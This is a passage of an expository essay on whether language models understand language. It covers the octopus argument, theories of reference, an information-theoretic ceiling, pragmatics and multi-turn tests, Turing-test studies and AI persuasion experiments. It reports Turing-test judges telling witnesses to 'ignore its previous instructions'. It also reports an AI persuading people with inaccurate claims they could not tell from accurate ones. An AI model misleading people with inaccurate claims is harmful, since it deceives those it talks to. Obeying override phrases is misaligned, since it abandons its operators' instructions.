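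Bender and Koller are less convincing on what a great deal of text might do. They argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies because people always have new things to say. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A system that had learned general patterns about ropes and sticks could answer messages that nobody had sent before. They are more open about translation. Some models had begun to translate between two languages after training on separate texts in each, without any translated sentences. They write that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If they can always reply that a skill does not require understanding, it is hard to think of a skill with text that would count against them.

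### Meaning as a role among other concepts

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) finds the octopus argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not others. Piantadosi and Hill reject the definition of meaning in the argument's first premise. They think a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory.

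Piantadosi and Hill use the example of a postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house, or exist only online. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so they argue that the things the word refers to cannot be what fixes its meaning. Roughly, a stamp is something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery, and changes when one of them does. When credit cards arrived, for example, everyone could see at once that they could be used to buy stamps. Other words, such as "justice", refer to no object, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists.

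If this is right, a model that has learned how stamps relate to letters and payment has part of the meaning of "stamp". Piantadosi and Hill think text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements. On their view, the octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like, but has others. They compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" meaningfully before they knew that water is H₂O.

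This account allows for an incremental route, in which adding pictures or actions would enrich meanings that a text-trained model already had in part. Bender and Koller also think that language models may become important components of a full solution, but they warn that steady progress may not lead to that solution.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that conceptual role theory applies most naturally to logical words such as "and" and "not", which do not refer to things in the world. It adds that, in this theory, a concept's role includes how it guides a person's actions. The role of the concept "coconut" would then include leading someone to reach for one, which the octopus cannot learn from the cable. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that text gives a model part of the meaning. They concede that the most human-like understanding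 may need perception and agency.

Their theory also does not show that any actual model has learned the right relations. They consider that an empirical question, and *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar position to the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who wants to settle it by studying models' internal representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes this approach and argues that the statistics of text can carry an implicit form of grounding. *Large language models have learned to use language* instead argues that learning language from data "actually works" and that use is what counts. This is a good answer to the claim that models merely parrot text, but it does not show whether they could connect the word "coconut" to an actual coconut.

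### Words that refer through a community

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) disputes the idea that a model receives only form. Suppose some ants happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a logic student, then sends the same words in a text message. He has just read that sentence, and it is his only information about Peano. Luke has still said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the result, whereas the ants have said nothing about anyone.

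Luke has never met Peano, and the one substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. So neither his experience nor his beliefs can explain why his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen attribute the reference to the word's history. Luke got the name from people who had got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. Similarly, many people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still mean beeches when they say "beech", partly because they defer to people who know the difference. The text that trains a language model has the same kind of history, so the model's word "Peano" may also refer to Peano.

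Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved this. The answer depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the others do. Small children have such intentions even though they can't explain them, ants do not, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to send sensible messages, they expect most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. Izzy is in much the same position as the octopus, but he has a human brain, which may be why people would be generous to him.

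Baggio and Murphy (2026), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply that the argument works only for names and for terms such as "water". "Democracy" and "love" cannot be traced to an object that somebody once named. "Here", "now" and "us" need a speaker at some place and time, among other people, and it is unclear what place a language model's "here" could refer to. They also think that, strictly speaking, only people refer to things, and that models cannot form the intentions needed to do so. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, goes further and denies that a word's history generally explains what it refers to.

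Baggio and Murphy seem right to restrict the causal theory to names and kind terms. Koch, who defends a similar theory, restricts it in the same way. Whether a chatbot's names refer still matters, because if "Peano" in a chatbot's biography of Peano referred to nobody, we could not call the biography's mistakes false.

The debate has less to do with understanding than it may seem. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, which they distinguish from Bender and Koller's question of whether a model can learn what words relate to. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. If reference requires so little knowledge, a model's words could refer to coconuts even if the model couldn't recognise one, and the fourth requirement, grounding, would remain largely unmet.

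### A proof about programming languages

Programmers often add checks to their code, such as a line asserting that two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller conceded that a suitably equipped learner could get some meaning from these checks. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) studies an idealised learner that can ask whether any two expressions are equal in a given context. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a finite number of questions is enough to reproduce the language's meanings. If values depend on context, a finite number may not be enough. Suppose a program tests whether *n* is less than a secret number, which may be infinite. A learner that has tried every *n* up to a million, and always got "true", still cannot tell whether the secret number is infinite or just over a million.

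The proof counts a single error as failure, a standard that no human speaker meets. If *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find the secret number quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder than code, but they say they have proved nothing about natural languages.

### Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use probabilities, so they can allow for errors. They ask how often a listener can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone, and define three variables:

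- M is the meaning the speaker intends.
- U is the utterance, the words the speaker produces.
- C is the context, which is everything else, including who is speaking, what is around them and what they have already said.

In the main example, two people have just had dinner, and one asks the other in Mandarin, "Have chewing gum?" Mandarin speakers can leave out "you" when it is obvious. Here M is the missing "you", U is the question without it, and C includes the dinner and the two people.

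Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. An even choice between two possibilities is one bit, and an even choice among four is two bits. H(M|U) is the average uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance, and H(M|U,C) is what remains once the listener has the context as well. The difference between them is the information that the context adds, I(M;C|U). Therefore:

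H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U)

People usually understand each other, so Cheng and Cotterell assume that H(M|U,C) is small. In that case, context would remove nearly all the uncertainty that the words leave.

The more uncertainty the words leave, the less often a listener can be right. A standard theorem, Fano's inequality, turns this into a ceiling. If there are N possible meanings and p is the probability of choosing the right one, then:

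p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(N − 1)

Here H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the uncertainty about whether the listener's answer is right. Since p is on both sides of the inequality, Cheng and Cotterell search numerically for the largest value that satisfies it. The ceiling applies to every listener that has only the utterance, including a perfect language model trained on unlimited text, because processing the words cannot add information about the speaker's meaning that they did not contain.

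Suppose the coworker's remark about the restaurant, "Last time I went there my hamburger came burnt and I walked out," has four possible meanings: "let's eat somewhere else", "I want my money back", "let's eat there" and "the food was excellent". The words rule out the last two and leave the first two equally likely, so one bit of uncertainty remains and H(M|U) = 1. Knowing whether the speaker is talking to a coworker or to the owner removes that uncertainty, so H(M|U,C) = 0 and I(M;C|U) = 1. With N = 4, the ceiling is about 0.81, since H₂(p) is about 0.70 at that value and 1 − (1 − 0.70) / 1.585 ≈ 0.81.

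But a listener without the context can only guess between two equally likely meanings, and will be right half the time. The ceiling is higher because less even probabilities can also give one bit of uncertainty. For example, if one meaning had a probability of 81 percent and the other three about 6 percent each, a listener who always chose the most likely meaning would be right 81 percent of the time. The theorem guarantees only that nobody can do better than the most favourable case, so the ceiling can be far above what anyone achieves.

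### Two tests on real language

Cheng and Cotterell first tested small neural networks on artificial languages, in which the researchers could set the amount of uncertainty exactly. The networks always stayed below the ceiling. They then tested six language models with between 2 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Three had been trained on text alone and three on both text and images. For each model, the researchers trained a small network to predict the speaker's meaning from the model's internal activity for a single utterance.

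The first test used 904,996 short subtitles from Chinese television. Each had one pronoun, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3 percent of cases. Models had to pick the pronoun from 12 options. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85 percent of the time. The ceiling was 94 percent according to the paper's text and 93 percent according to a figure caption. No model exceeded the ceiling or did much better than the baseline.

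Most of this accuracy comes from subtitles that include the pronoun. If a system gets all of those right, an overall score of 0.85 means it recovers only about 26 percent of the dropped pronouns, while 0.94 would allow about 70 percent. So the models performed well below the theoretical limit. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that the utterance contains little information about the missing pronoun, and that viewers rely on what they see and on the social situation. That is plausible, but viewers have also heard the previous lines, which the models did not receive.

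The ceiling is also questionable. It appears to be based on only the 13 forms of utterance that Cheng and Cotterell count in this test, the 12 pronouns and the gap, but the models received the whole subtitle. Its other words can contain clues, since people seldom ask whether they themselves have chewing gum. A model that used such clues well could therefore beat the ceiling without contradicting the theorem.

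The second test used a game in which two players see the same three colour chips. One player describes a target chip, for example as "Darkish red", and the other clicks on it. The models received only the descriptions from 38,975 successful rounds and had to estimate each target's position in a three-dimensional colour space, with each dimension scaled from 0 to 1. An estimate counted as correct if it was less than 0.2 from the target. The ceiling was 0.70, and again every model stayed below it.

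This ceiling is also an estimate. Players can describe colours in so many ways that Cheng and Cotterell could not calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, so they used a trained classifier's uncertainty instead. A better classifier might have been less uncertain, which would have raised the ceiling.

The proof for continuous meanings, such as colours, also has a gap. Cheng and Cotterell place marker points in the space of meanings and wrongly assume that any estimate within the tolerance identifies the marker nearest to the true meaning. Suppose meanings are numbers from 0 to 1, the markers are at 0, 0.5 and 1, the tolerance is 0.25, and the true number is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.3. An estimate of 0.25 is always within the tolerance, but it doesn't reveal whether the nearest marker is 0 or 0.5. Their method caps the probability of success at about 0.77, although this estimate always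 succeeds. The theorem for a finite list of meanings follows directly from Fano's inequality and does not have this problem.

### Does the ceiling limit what a system can learn?

The theorem is about interpreting one utterance, although the paper's title is about learning language from textual corpora. Cheng and Cotterell connect the two by saying that "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". But the theorem's limit on interpretation applies equally to people. A native speaker of Mandarin who reads "Have chewing gum?" on a scrap of paper cannot be sure who is supposed to have the gum, and nobody would conclude that she has not learned Mandarin. Knowing a language partly means knowing how context changes what an utterance means, and the theorem does not establish whether a system can learn that from text.

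The theorem also leaves out the octopus's main difficulty, which is that the octopus never receives a message paired with its meaning. Cheng and Cotterell's decoders trained on such pairs, because the subtitle collection came with the missing pronouns filled in and the game had recorded the target colours. The theorem shows that even this help cannot make up for missing context. Bender and Koller's third premise is that a learner without such help can never discover what words relate to. The theorem neither proves this premise nor depends on it.

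A corpus, moreover, does not consist of isolated utterances. The abstract describes the missing context as "extralinguistic", but the paper's definition of C includes the earlier conversation, and a language model with a long context window can read that. If T is the earlier text and X is the rest of the context, the information that context adds has two parts:

I(M;C|U) = I(M;T|U) + I(M;X|U,T)

A model that reads the earlier text can gain the first part but not the second. If the line before "Have chewing gum?" was "My breath smells of garlic", most readers could fill in the missing "you". Novels also describe the room, the people and their gestures. Neither test measured how much uncertainty would remain after a model had read all this. Cheng and Cotterell name richer contexts as a subject for further work.

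The limit probably matters most for language at the face-to-face end of David Schlangen's scale. A text-only reader of an encyclopedia, at the other end, should lose little. But when someone at a dinner table points and says "Put that over there," the words don't identify the object or the place. A system without access to the table cannot work out what the speaker wants, however it was trained.

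Images can help a model in two ways. As training data, captioned pictures link words to things, a link the octopus lacked. As input during a conversation, a picture can supply part of the context. A model that could see the three colour chips would only have to choose among three colours instead of searching the whole colour space. In the tests, the researchers gave the three image-trained models the words without the pictures, so these models got only the first kind of help. We can therefore learn little from their results about models that can see what the speaker sees.

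In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against assuming that a camera or a robot body is enough to ground meaning. A model that receives pixels might learn only patterns among them, while a text-only model might develop internal states that track the world. They argue that grounding depends on whether training selected those states for carrying information that guides successful behaviour.

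Developers also train models on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Cheng and Cotterell note that this gives a model information about successful communication that raw text lacks, so models trained this way are no longer language models in Bender and Koller's narrow sense. *Large language models have learned to use language* describes the effect on the public, which ignored GPT-3 but was "blown away" by the further-trained version released as ChatGPT. Feedback can teach a model which meaning people usually intend, or to ask when a request is unclear, but it cannot tell the model what a particular speaker meant by an ambiguous sentence.

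Someone who isn't sure who is supposed to have the chewing gum can find out by asking, "Who, me?" The theorem doesn't cover such questions. Cheng and Cotterell analyse a single message sent in one direction between people who already share the same context, and they acknowledge that real speakers often have to establish common ground first.

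## Conversation: intention, common ground and the Turing test

A listener can ask "Who, me?" because the speaker is there to answer. In a conversation, the listener has to infer what the speaker means, keep track of what both of them have accepted, and notice and repair misunderstandings. A quiz clue or an exam question requires little of this, since it is already complete and nobody will explain it further. Conversation is therefore the natural place to look for the fifth requirement, grasp of the speaker's intention and of common ground.

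### How partners understand each other

The philosopher Paul Grice published the best-known account of indirect meaning in 1975. He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate, which includes saying enough but not too much, saying what they believe to be true, being relevant and being clear. Listeners can use these expectations to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. Take the coworker who answers a suggestion for lunch with "Last time I went there my hamburger came burnt and I walked out." Her colleague could reason as follows:

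1. She has told me about a past meal, but we are deciding where to eat today, and taken literally her remark doesn't help.
2. I have no reason to think she has stopped cooperating, so the remark is presumably relevant.
3. It is relevant if she thinks the food there may still be bad and doesn't want to go.
4. She knows that I can work this out, and she has done nothing to stop me.
5. So she means that we should eat somewhere else.

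Grice called such a meaning an implicature. He claimed only that people could go through these steps, not that they consciously do. The reasoning requires common sense about restaurants and beliefs about what she thinks her colleague can infer. She can cancel the implicature without contradicting herself by adding "but they have a new cook, so let's try it again." A system therefore can't simply store "let's eat somewhere else" as the meaning of her sentence.

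Clark and Brennan explain how the two speakers then make sure they have understood each other. Suppose he suggests the noodle bar on Mill Street instead. She asks, "By the bank?" and he says, "No, by the station." She replies, "Oh, that one. One o'clock?"

In Clark and Brennan's terms, his suggestion is at first only a presentation. It becomes common ground once she has accepted it, which means both have good reason to believe she has understood. Her question about the bank shows him that she may have the wrong place in mind, and his correction repairs this. She acknowledges the correction with "Oh, that one." Her next question, "One o'clock?", is stronger evidence that she has understood, because it makes sense as a reply only if she knows which place he means and is willing to go.

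How much evidence of understanding conversation partners need depends on their purpose. A nod may be enough for lunch plans, while someone taking down a phone number will often repeat the digits. Partners also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker could give a full address at the start, but a short description and a quick clarifying question can take less effort overall. Schlangen points out that people can make such repairs promptly because they process speech as it arrives. In 2023, he considered this very different from what NLP researchers usually assumed.

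### Models as listeners and speakers

A question can take something false for granted, as in "How old is the current king of France?" A good answer has to reject the assumption, or presupposition, that France has a king. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared how well 14 language models produce appropriate language (the "speaker" role) with how well they judge it (the "listener" role).

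One task used German political questions with false presuppositions. As speakers, models had to answer the question. As listeners, they had to classify an answer as accepting the presupposition, rejecting it or leaving the matter unclear. On one set of questions, the small model Mistral-7B rejected only 2 percent of the presuppositions but classified more than 30 percent of the answers correctly. Sieker and Zarrieß took such gaps as evidence that models find judging easier. However, guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent. The listener was also told the false presupposition, whereas the speaker had to notice it. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether Mistral was a better listener than speaker.

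Another task allows a fairer comparison. Models read short German stories and either chose a word ("the" or "a", "both" or "all") or judged whether someone else's choice was appropriate. The right choice depends on what the listener already knows. English speakers, for example, say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because everyone knows there is only one in our sky. Many models again did better at judging, and Qwen-3-14B was 56 percentage points more accurate at it. But the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always chose the right word and were 14 and 18 points *less* accurate when judging. Sieker and Zarrieß acknowledge that their tasks did not cover implicature or repair, the abilities the two coworkers used.

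The reasoning Grice described depends on beliefs about another person's thoughts. In people, reasoning about other minds and interpreting indirect remarks appear to use some of the same brain regions. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, investigated whether the two abilities also share mechanisms inside language models. They gave 48 models 22 tests of reasoning about minds and 16 of pragmatics. Models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Scores on reasoning about minds also predicted pragmatics scores better than two general language tests did, which suggests that the correlation is not only due to some models being better at everything.

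The researchers then examined the internal activity of 20 of the models. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the question is where he will look first. In a comparison story, a printed bus timetable is out of date, and the question is what it shows. Both stories involve outdated information, but only Tom's involves a false belief. Using several sets of such stories, the researchers found the units in each model whose activity differed most between the two kinds and set their activity to zero. These units never made up more than 1 percent of the total. Scores fell on both reasoning about minds and pragmatics, and they fell further than when the researchers switched off the same number of units whose activity differed least.

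This is some evidence for shared mechanisms, but Tsvilodub and colleagues could not confirm their prediction that the damage would be greater for pragmatics than for general language ability, because the difference was too uncertain. Switching off the units also hurt performance on a task that requires tracking where objects are, so the shared mechanism may partly be something like a situation model. Oddly, switching off the units found with stories about a speaker's intentions, such as irony and deceit, did not have the predicted effect. The comparison with units that hardly respond to the difference between the stories is also lenient, because those units may not matter much for any task.

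### Instructions that arrive in pieces

All of these tests used single prompts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave models the same task either in one message or spread over several. One example asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the details one at a time.

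A person would probably ask what Jay has to do to get ready. The models often tried to answer too soon. Given only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, a model might answer three hours. The next detail is that eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and the right answer is five hours. A model that relies too much on its earlier answer will get this wrong.

Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent when the instructions were split across multiple turns. When they put the same pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording did not explain the drop. The drop occurred even in two-turn conversations.

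The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared the best results with the worst. The best results fell by only 16 percent, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The same model could therefore solve a problem in one conversation and fail at it in another with the same information. Besides answering too early, models gave long replies full of their own assumptions and gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation.

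On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93 with complete instructions and 59 when they came in pieces. Adding a final turn that repeated everything the user had said raised the second score to 77. In a real conversation, however, the last turn isn't known in advance. Repeating the earlier information at every turn avoids this problem, but it raised the score only from 59 to 65.

Another language model played the user, with instructions to supply the next piece of information, not to point out mistakes. A real user might have said, "No, you forgot that they melt." But Laban and Hayashi expected real conversations to be harder for the models, because people digress and may never supply everything a task needs. They did not test people in the assistant's role, so we can't say how much of the fall is specific to machines.

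The problem persists in some newer models. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found that all five models it tested did worse when given instructions in pieces, but the size of the loss varied greatly by model and task. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 by the second follow-up. But the follow-up questions may have been harder, whereas Laban and Hayashi kept the task the same.

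Other results suggest that the problem is not inherent in language models. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that could search documents on questions spread over several turns. Searching did not eliminate the problem, but at least one model did nearly as well as it had in a single turn. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tested whether assistants could use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 was almost unaffected by changes in the state of the conversation, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku and most open models got clearly worse. Far stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so these failures are not a reliable guide to the best current systems.

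### Passing as human

In Turing's original version of his test, the judge talks to the person and the machine at the same time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran this version with 284 people, who were either psychology students in San Diego or online workers. Conversations lasted up to five minutes. In a second experiment, with 205 online workers, they lasted 15 minutes.

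Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules to turn a user's words into replies.

| System | Persona prompt | Judged human, 5 minutes | Judged human, 15 minutes |
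|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

If judges could not tell the machine from the human, they would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt significantly more often than they picked the actual human. GPT-5's 59 percent was only marginally above chance.

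The judges made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games. They asked about things like opinions, feelings and experiences in half of the games, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as typing errors, or how smoothly the conversation went. Judges who wrote something bizarre, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, were right most often, but few did either. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

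Common ground may have helped the students, who could ask each other about campus life. They chose Llama with the persona prompt as the human 45 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the online workers. Even so, they chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over their fellow students 69 percent of the time. The researchers had told the models some of what the students knew in advance, including the current psychology courses.

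The conversations contained clues that the judges missed. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games and asked which conversation in each pair was with a human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the original judges. Its accuracy fell from 96 percent to 59 percent when the machine had used the persona prompt, so the persona misled it too. Claude may have had an unfair advantage, because its training data could have included text by the older models it had to identify. Still, other methods may be able to detect a machine that people can't distinguish from a human.

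### Debating and persuading

IBM followed Watson with Project Debater, a system that argued aloud with people. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in front of an audience in San Francisco. The motion was that governments should subsidise preschools, and both sides had 15 minutes to prepare. Project Debater built its speeches from arguments and evidence in a huge collection of articles. For its rebuttal, it prepared answers to points its opponent might make, then listened for those points. Natarajan won by changing more of the audience's minds.

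In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that newer systems were better than experts at a different task, persuading people. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with someone arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The 56 expert debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies to argue for and spent about eight paid hours on research.

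| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured against a chat about something unrelated to politics. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

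The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It replied within a second and wrote 294 words at a time, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under these limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the limited AI with only four or five claims per conversation, judging by the increase reported after coaching.

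In the 2011 poll on machine intelligence, one respondent named winning an Oxford Union-style debate as a milestone that would mean human-level AI was near. In such a debate, speakers argue aloud before a large audience, answer the other side's points, deal with interruptions and face a vote at the end. Project Debater attempted something close to this and lost. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI and the debaters each wrote privately to one person at a time, and nobody argued the opposite case. Fixed speaking times in a debate would also keep an AI from using its greater speed, so the better comparison is the result under human limits, which was a tie. These experiments don't show that AI has reached the milestone, but a tie with champions at their own pace suggests that making good arguments is no longer the main obstacle.

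### Do these successes require understanding?

Jones and Bergen make a good case that passing the Turing test takes more than tricks. A machine can fail for a superficial reason, such as an unusual style, but to pass, it has to seem more human than about half of the people it competes with. It must also respond sensibly to whatever the judge brings up. ELIZA's simple rules fell far short of this, and it did worse in the longer test. Watson would have done badly too, since it did not receive its opponents' answers and so could repeat a wrong one.

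But the scores are a poor measure of how much a system understands. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it is far superior at almost any task that involves language. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, mainly by changing how the model presented itself, and it's hard to believe that it also doubled the model's understanding of the judges' questions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like." That requires thinking about what the judge expects, which is part of the fifth requirement, and the researchers had done much of that thinking for the models. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen concede that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

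Most of the games also gave the partners little chance to build common ground or repair a misunderstanding. The median five-minute game had eight messages. The 15-minute conversations had a median of 22, which makes them better evidence, but even those were too short for anyone to ask about something agreed the previous week.

Persuasion seems to require more attention to the other person, since a persuader has to deal with that person's objections. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the different groups of human persuaders. People who discussed donations also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. However, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. A leaflet can also change someone's mind, though it has no understanding.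 None of the experiments included a group that only read the AI's claims, so we don't know how much of the AI's success depended on responding to what people said.

Researchers could test this by having some participants raise an objection that rests on a misunderstanding of the AI's last message. A persuader that understood the objection would notice the mistake and clear it up, as the coworker did with the noodle bar, while one that relied on the volume of its facts would just supply more.

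## Language models: how far one general method has been extended

The systems that passed the Turing test and out-persuaded professional canvassers were language models. Developers have extended these models for years by adding new training and new kinds of input while keeping the basic design, so they are the strongest case for an incremental route. The contribution of each addition is fairly clear, but it is harder to establish how much understanding the models acquired.

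### What each stage added

Computers were predicting words long before ChatGPT. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) recounts that speech-recognition programs used word prediction to choose between possible transcriptions. By the 1990s, models estimated a sentence's probability from the frequencies of sequences of up to five words, so they could not use a word that came ten words earlier.

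Today's models are mostly Transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A Transformer represents each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly adjusts the list to fit the context. *Understanding Large Language Models* gives the example of "bat", whose numbers may at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment, but the animal part can disappear if "baseball" came earlier. During training, the model gives every possible next word a probability. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this penalty.

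Predicting the next word well requires grammar. After "The man who ordered the hamburgers", "was" is likely and "were" is not. It also requires some knowledge of the world, for example to predict that a man whose hamburger arrived burned probably refused to eat it or pay for it. Next-word prediction therefore trained models directly in grammar, and in knowledge of the world to the extent that people's writing reveals what they know.

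More parameters, text and computing power strengthened both. They also brought a temporary form of the sixth requirement, learning from what one is told. GPT-3, released in 2020, could learn a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to the network.

GPT-3 was still awkward to use. Popescu-Belis explains that learning to predict text had not taught it to answer questions, so it might reword a question instead. Around 2022, OpenAI trained it further on tens of thousands of instructions paired with suitable responses. The company also trained a second model to predict how people would rate a response, and used the predicted ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. This further training helped with the fifth requirement, because people who ask a question usually want an answer.

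Training on instructions may mostly make a model's existing knowledge usable. *Large language models have learned to use language* describes preliminary tests in which models trained only on prediction could write implausible sentences but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. They seemed to gain that ability after further training on a small set of instructions, none of which asked for judgments about grammar.

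Developers next used reinforcement learning to train models to write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps help with the third requirement, a situation model, because they help a language model keep track of changes, such as Jay's snowballs melting while he makes more. Researchers had earlier achieved a similar effect by putting worked examples in the prompt, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that this helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

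Many models now convert images into the same kind of units as words, which helps with grounding, the fourth requirement. Training on text alone can leave gaps in a model's understanding. In one test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, expects chocolate. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* cites a later study in which many such errors disappeared once the text stated what transparency implied. The models could apparently reason about a character's beliefs but had not connected "transparent" with being able to see inside.

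A program outside the network provides the model's tools and memory. It lets the model search the web, run code or save notes, and adds the results to the model's input. Search extends the model's knowledge of the world, and saved notes partly meet the sixth requirement.

### A change of method, followed by an extension

Since about 2018, OpenAI and its competitors have kept the Transformer and next-word prediction and built on them. Earlier work had less continuity. Language models were not developed from Watson's scorers, SHRDLU's definitions or Cyc's statements, and Popescu-Belis counts three changes of approach in machine translation alone over the past twenty years. Human ratings and reinforcement learning changed the network's training goal from imitating text to earning rewards, but developers applied them to networks that had already learned grammar and a great many facts from prediction.

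Early language models were also unusual in covering almost every subject, though shallowly, so their developers could work on depth. SHRDLU could do a lot within one tiny subject, but its method failed when the subject grew. Nearly every part of a language model's network could also learn, whereas NELL's builders found that its fixed parts limited it.

It can be hard to tell whether a method has reached its limit. In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers thought the design might be responsible and suggested trying a network that processes text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but about three times as many parameters, beat chance.

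Results from successive models show that grammar came first and functional competence followed unevenly.

| Model | What it could do | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Write fluent made-up articles from a title and a prompt | Could not complete "Three plus five equals" |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Add three-digit numbers with 80% accuracy | At chance on Word in Context |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Solve about as many false-belief puzzles as six-year-olds | About 10 points below people on a new set of tests about other minds |
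| Leading models of 2025 | Reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Many misread everyday sentences with "if" |

### Did abilities appear suddenly?

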